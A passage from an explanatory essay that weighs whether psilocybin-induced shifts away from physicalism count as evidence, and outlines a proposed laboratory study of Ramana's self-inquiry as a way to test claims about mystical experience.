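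The survey had no comparison group, and the people who kept answering for six months may have been those most impressed by the ceremony. Lucid News' *Researchers Ask if Psychedelics Inevitably Turn You into a Mystic* adds that 90% of respondents identified as white and that most lived in the United States or Britain. A randomised trial gives better evidence that the treatment caused the change. Thirty people with depression received psilocybin therapy and 29 took escitalopram, a standard antidepressant, for six weeks. Beliefs shifted away from physicalism in the psilocybin group (an effect size of 0.45) but not reliably in the escitalopram group (0.2). The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance, on a test that looked for a change in one direction.

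Timmermann and colleagues also found that people's beliefs changed more when they felt emotionally in tune with others at the ceremony, and that the strength of this link depended on how readily they conformed to their peers. The researchers suggest that the wider psychedelic culture may then sustain the new beliefs.

The study doesn't show that the drug tricks people into rejecting physicalism, or that it helps them see the truth. If you believe that your train leaves at noon because you read the timetable, you have good evidence, because the timetable would probably have given a different time if the train left at one. A dream that the train leaves at noon is no evidence either way, because you would have had the same dream whenever the train left. Psilocybin acts on serotonin receptors, and as far as anyone knows it would have the same effect on people's opinions whether panpsychism was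 true or false. A neuroscience degree might make students more physicalist, and that wouldn't show that physicalism was false either.

A believer could compare the drug to glasses, which also change what people believe by changing how they see, but nobody can check the claim that the cosmos is conscious the way we can check glasses, by walking up to a sign and reading it. The study does weaken the argument that these beliefs are likely to be true because many people share them. If group feeling and conformity help produce the beliefs, many people leaving a ceremony with the same conviction is weaker evidence than if each had reached it alone. The same could be true of a monastery, although this study did not look at meditation.

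### Studying self-inquiry without its metaphysics

Ramana taught others to repeat what he had done at sixteen, and his method is now called self-inquiry. Tirumalasetti (2026), in *Who am I?*, proposes to study it in the laboratory while setting aside Advaita's claims about the universe. The instructions are short:

1. When a thought, emotion or memory arises, notice it and don't follow it.
2. Ask to whom it arises.
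3. Answer, "To me."
4. Ask, "Who am I?"
5. Hold on to the feeling of "I", and start again whenever the mind wanders.

The question in step 4 is meant to turn attention from the thought to the person who seems to be having it, not to get a description such as "a nurse from Leeds". Ramana said that if people keep their attention there, the sense of being a separate "I" eventually dissolves.

Earlier brain studies of losing the self mostly used Buddhist meditators, and in one of the largest each person reached the state in their own way. Self-inquiry would give everyone the same procedure. Researchers could also compare a person's brain activity when they hold on to the feeling of "I" (step 5) with their activity when they merely notice a thought (step 1). Tirumalasetti points out that step 5 is harder, lasts longer and always comes later, so a study would have to allow for difficulty and tiredness.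 Very experienced meditators might also have too few stray thoughts for step 1, so she recommends people who have some practice in meditation but are new to self-inquiry.

The proposal has produced no data yet. Tirumalasetti cautions that researchers would be studying a person's recognition that self and world are not divided, without measuring whether the two are in fact one.

A study like this could help settle the dispute between Katz and Forman. Researchers could teach the five steps to committed Christians, Buddhists and atheists, without telling them what is supposed to happen, and have people who don't know each participant's background compare the reports. Katz's position would be harder to defend if all three groups described the same thing, and easier if the Christians reported finding God and the Buddhists reported finding impermanence. The test would not be perfect, because asking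 "Who am I?" already suggests there is an "I" to look for.

A report can help decide whether consciousness depends on the brain only if it is much more likely on one view than on the other. "I was boundless" does not meet this standard. Identifying a hidden picture, like those used in the near-death studies, would come much closer if the meditator's brain was inactive at the time, but no contemplative has yet done this.

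Even if a meditator did read a hidden picture, that would not establish perennial idealism, because a dualist could explain it just as well. Albahari designed her theory to fit whatever regularities science finds, so it doesn't predict that meditators will read hidden pictures, and it would not count against her theory if none ever did. But the fact that their brains were working the whole time doesn't favor her theory over emergence either.
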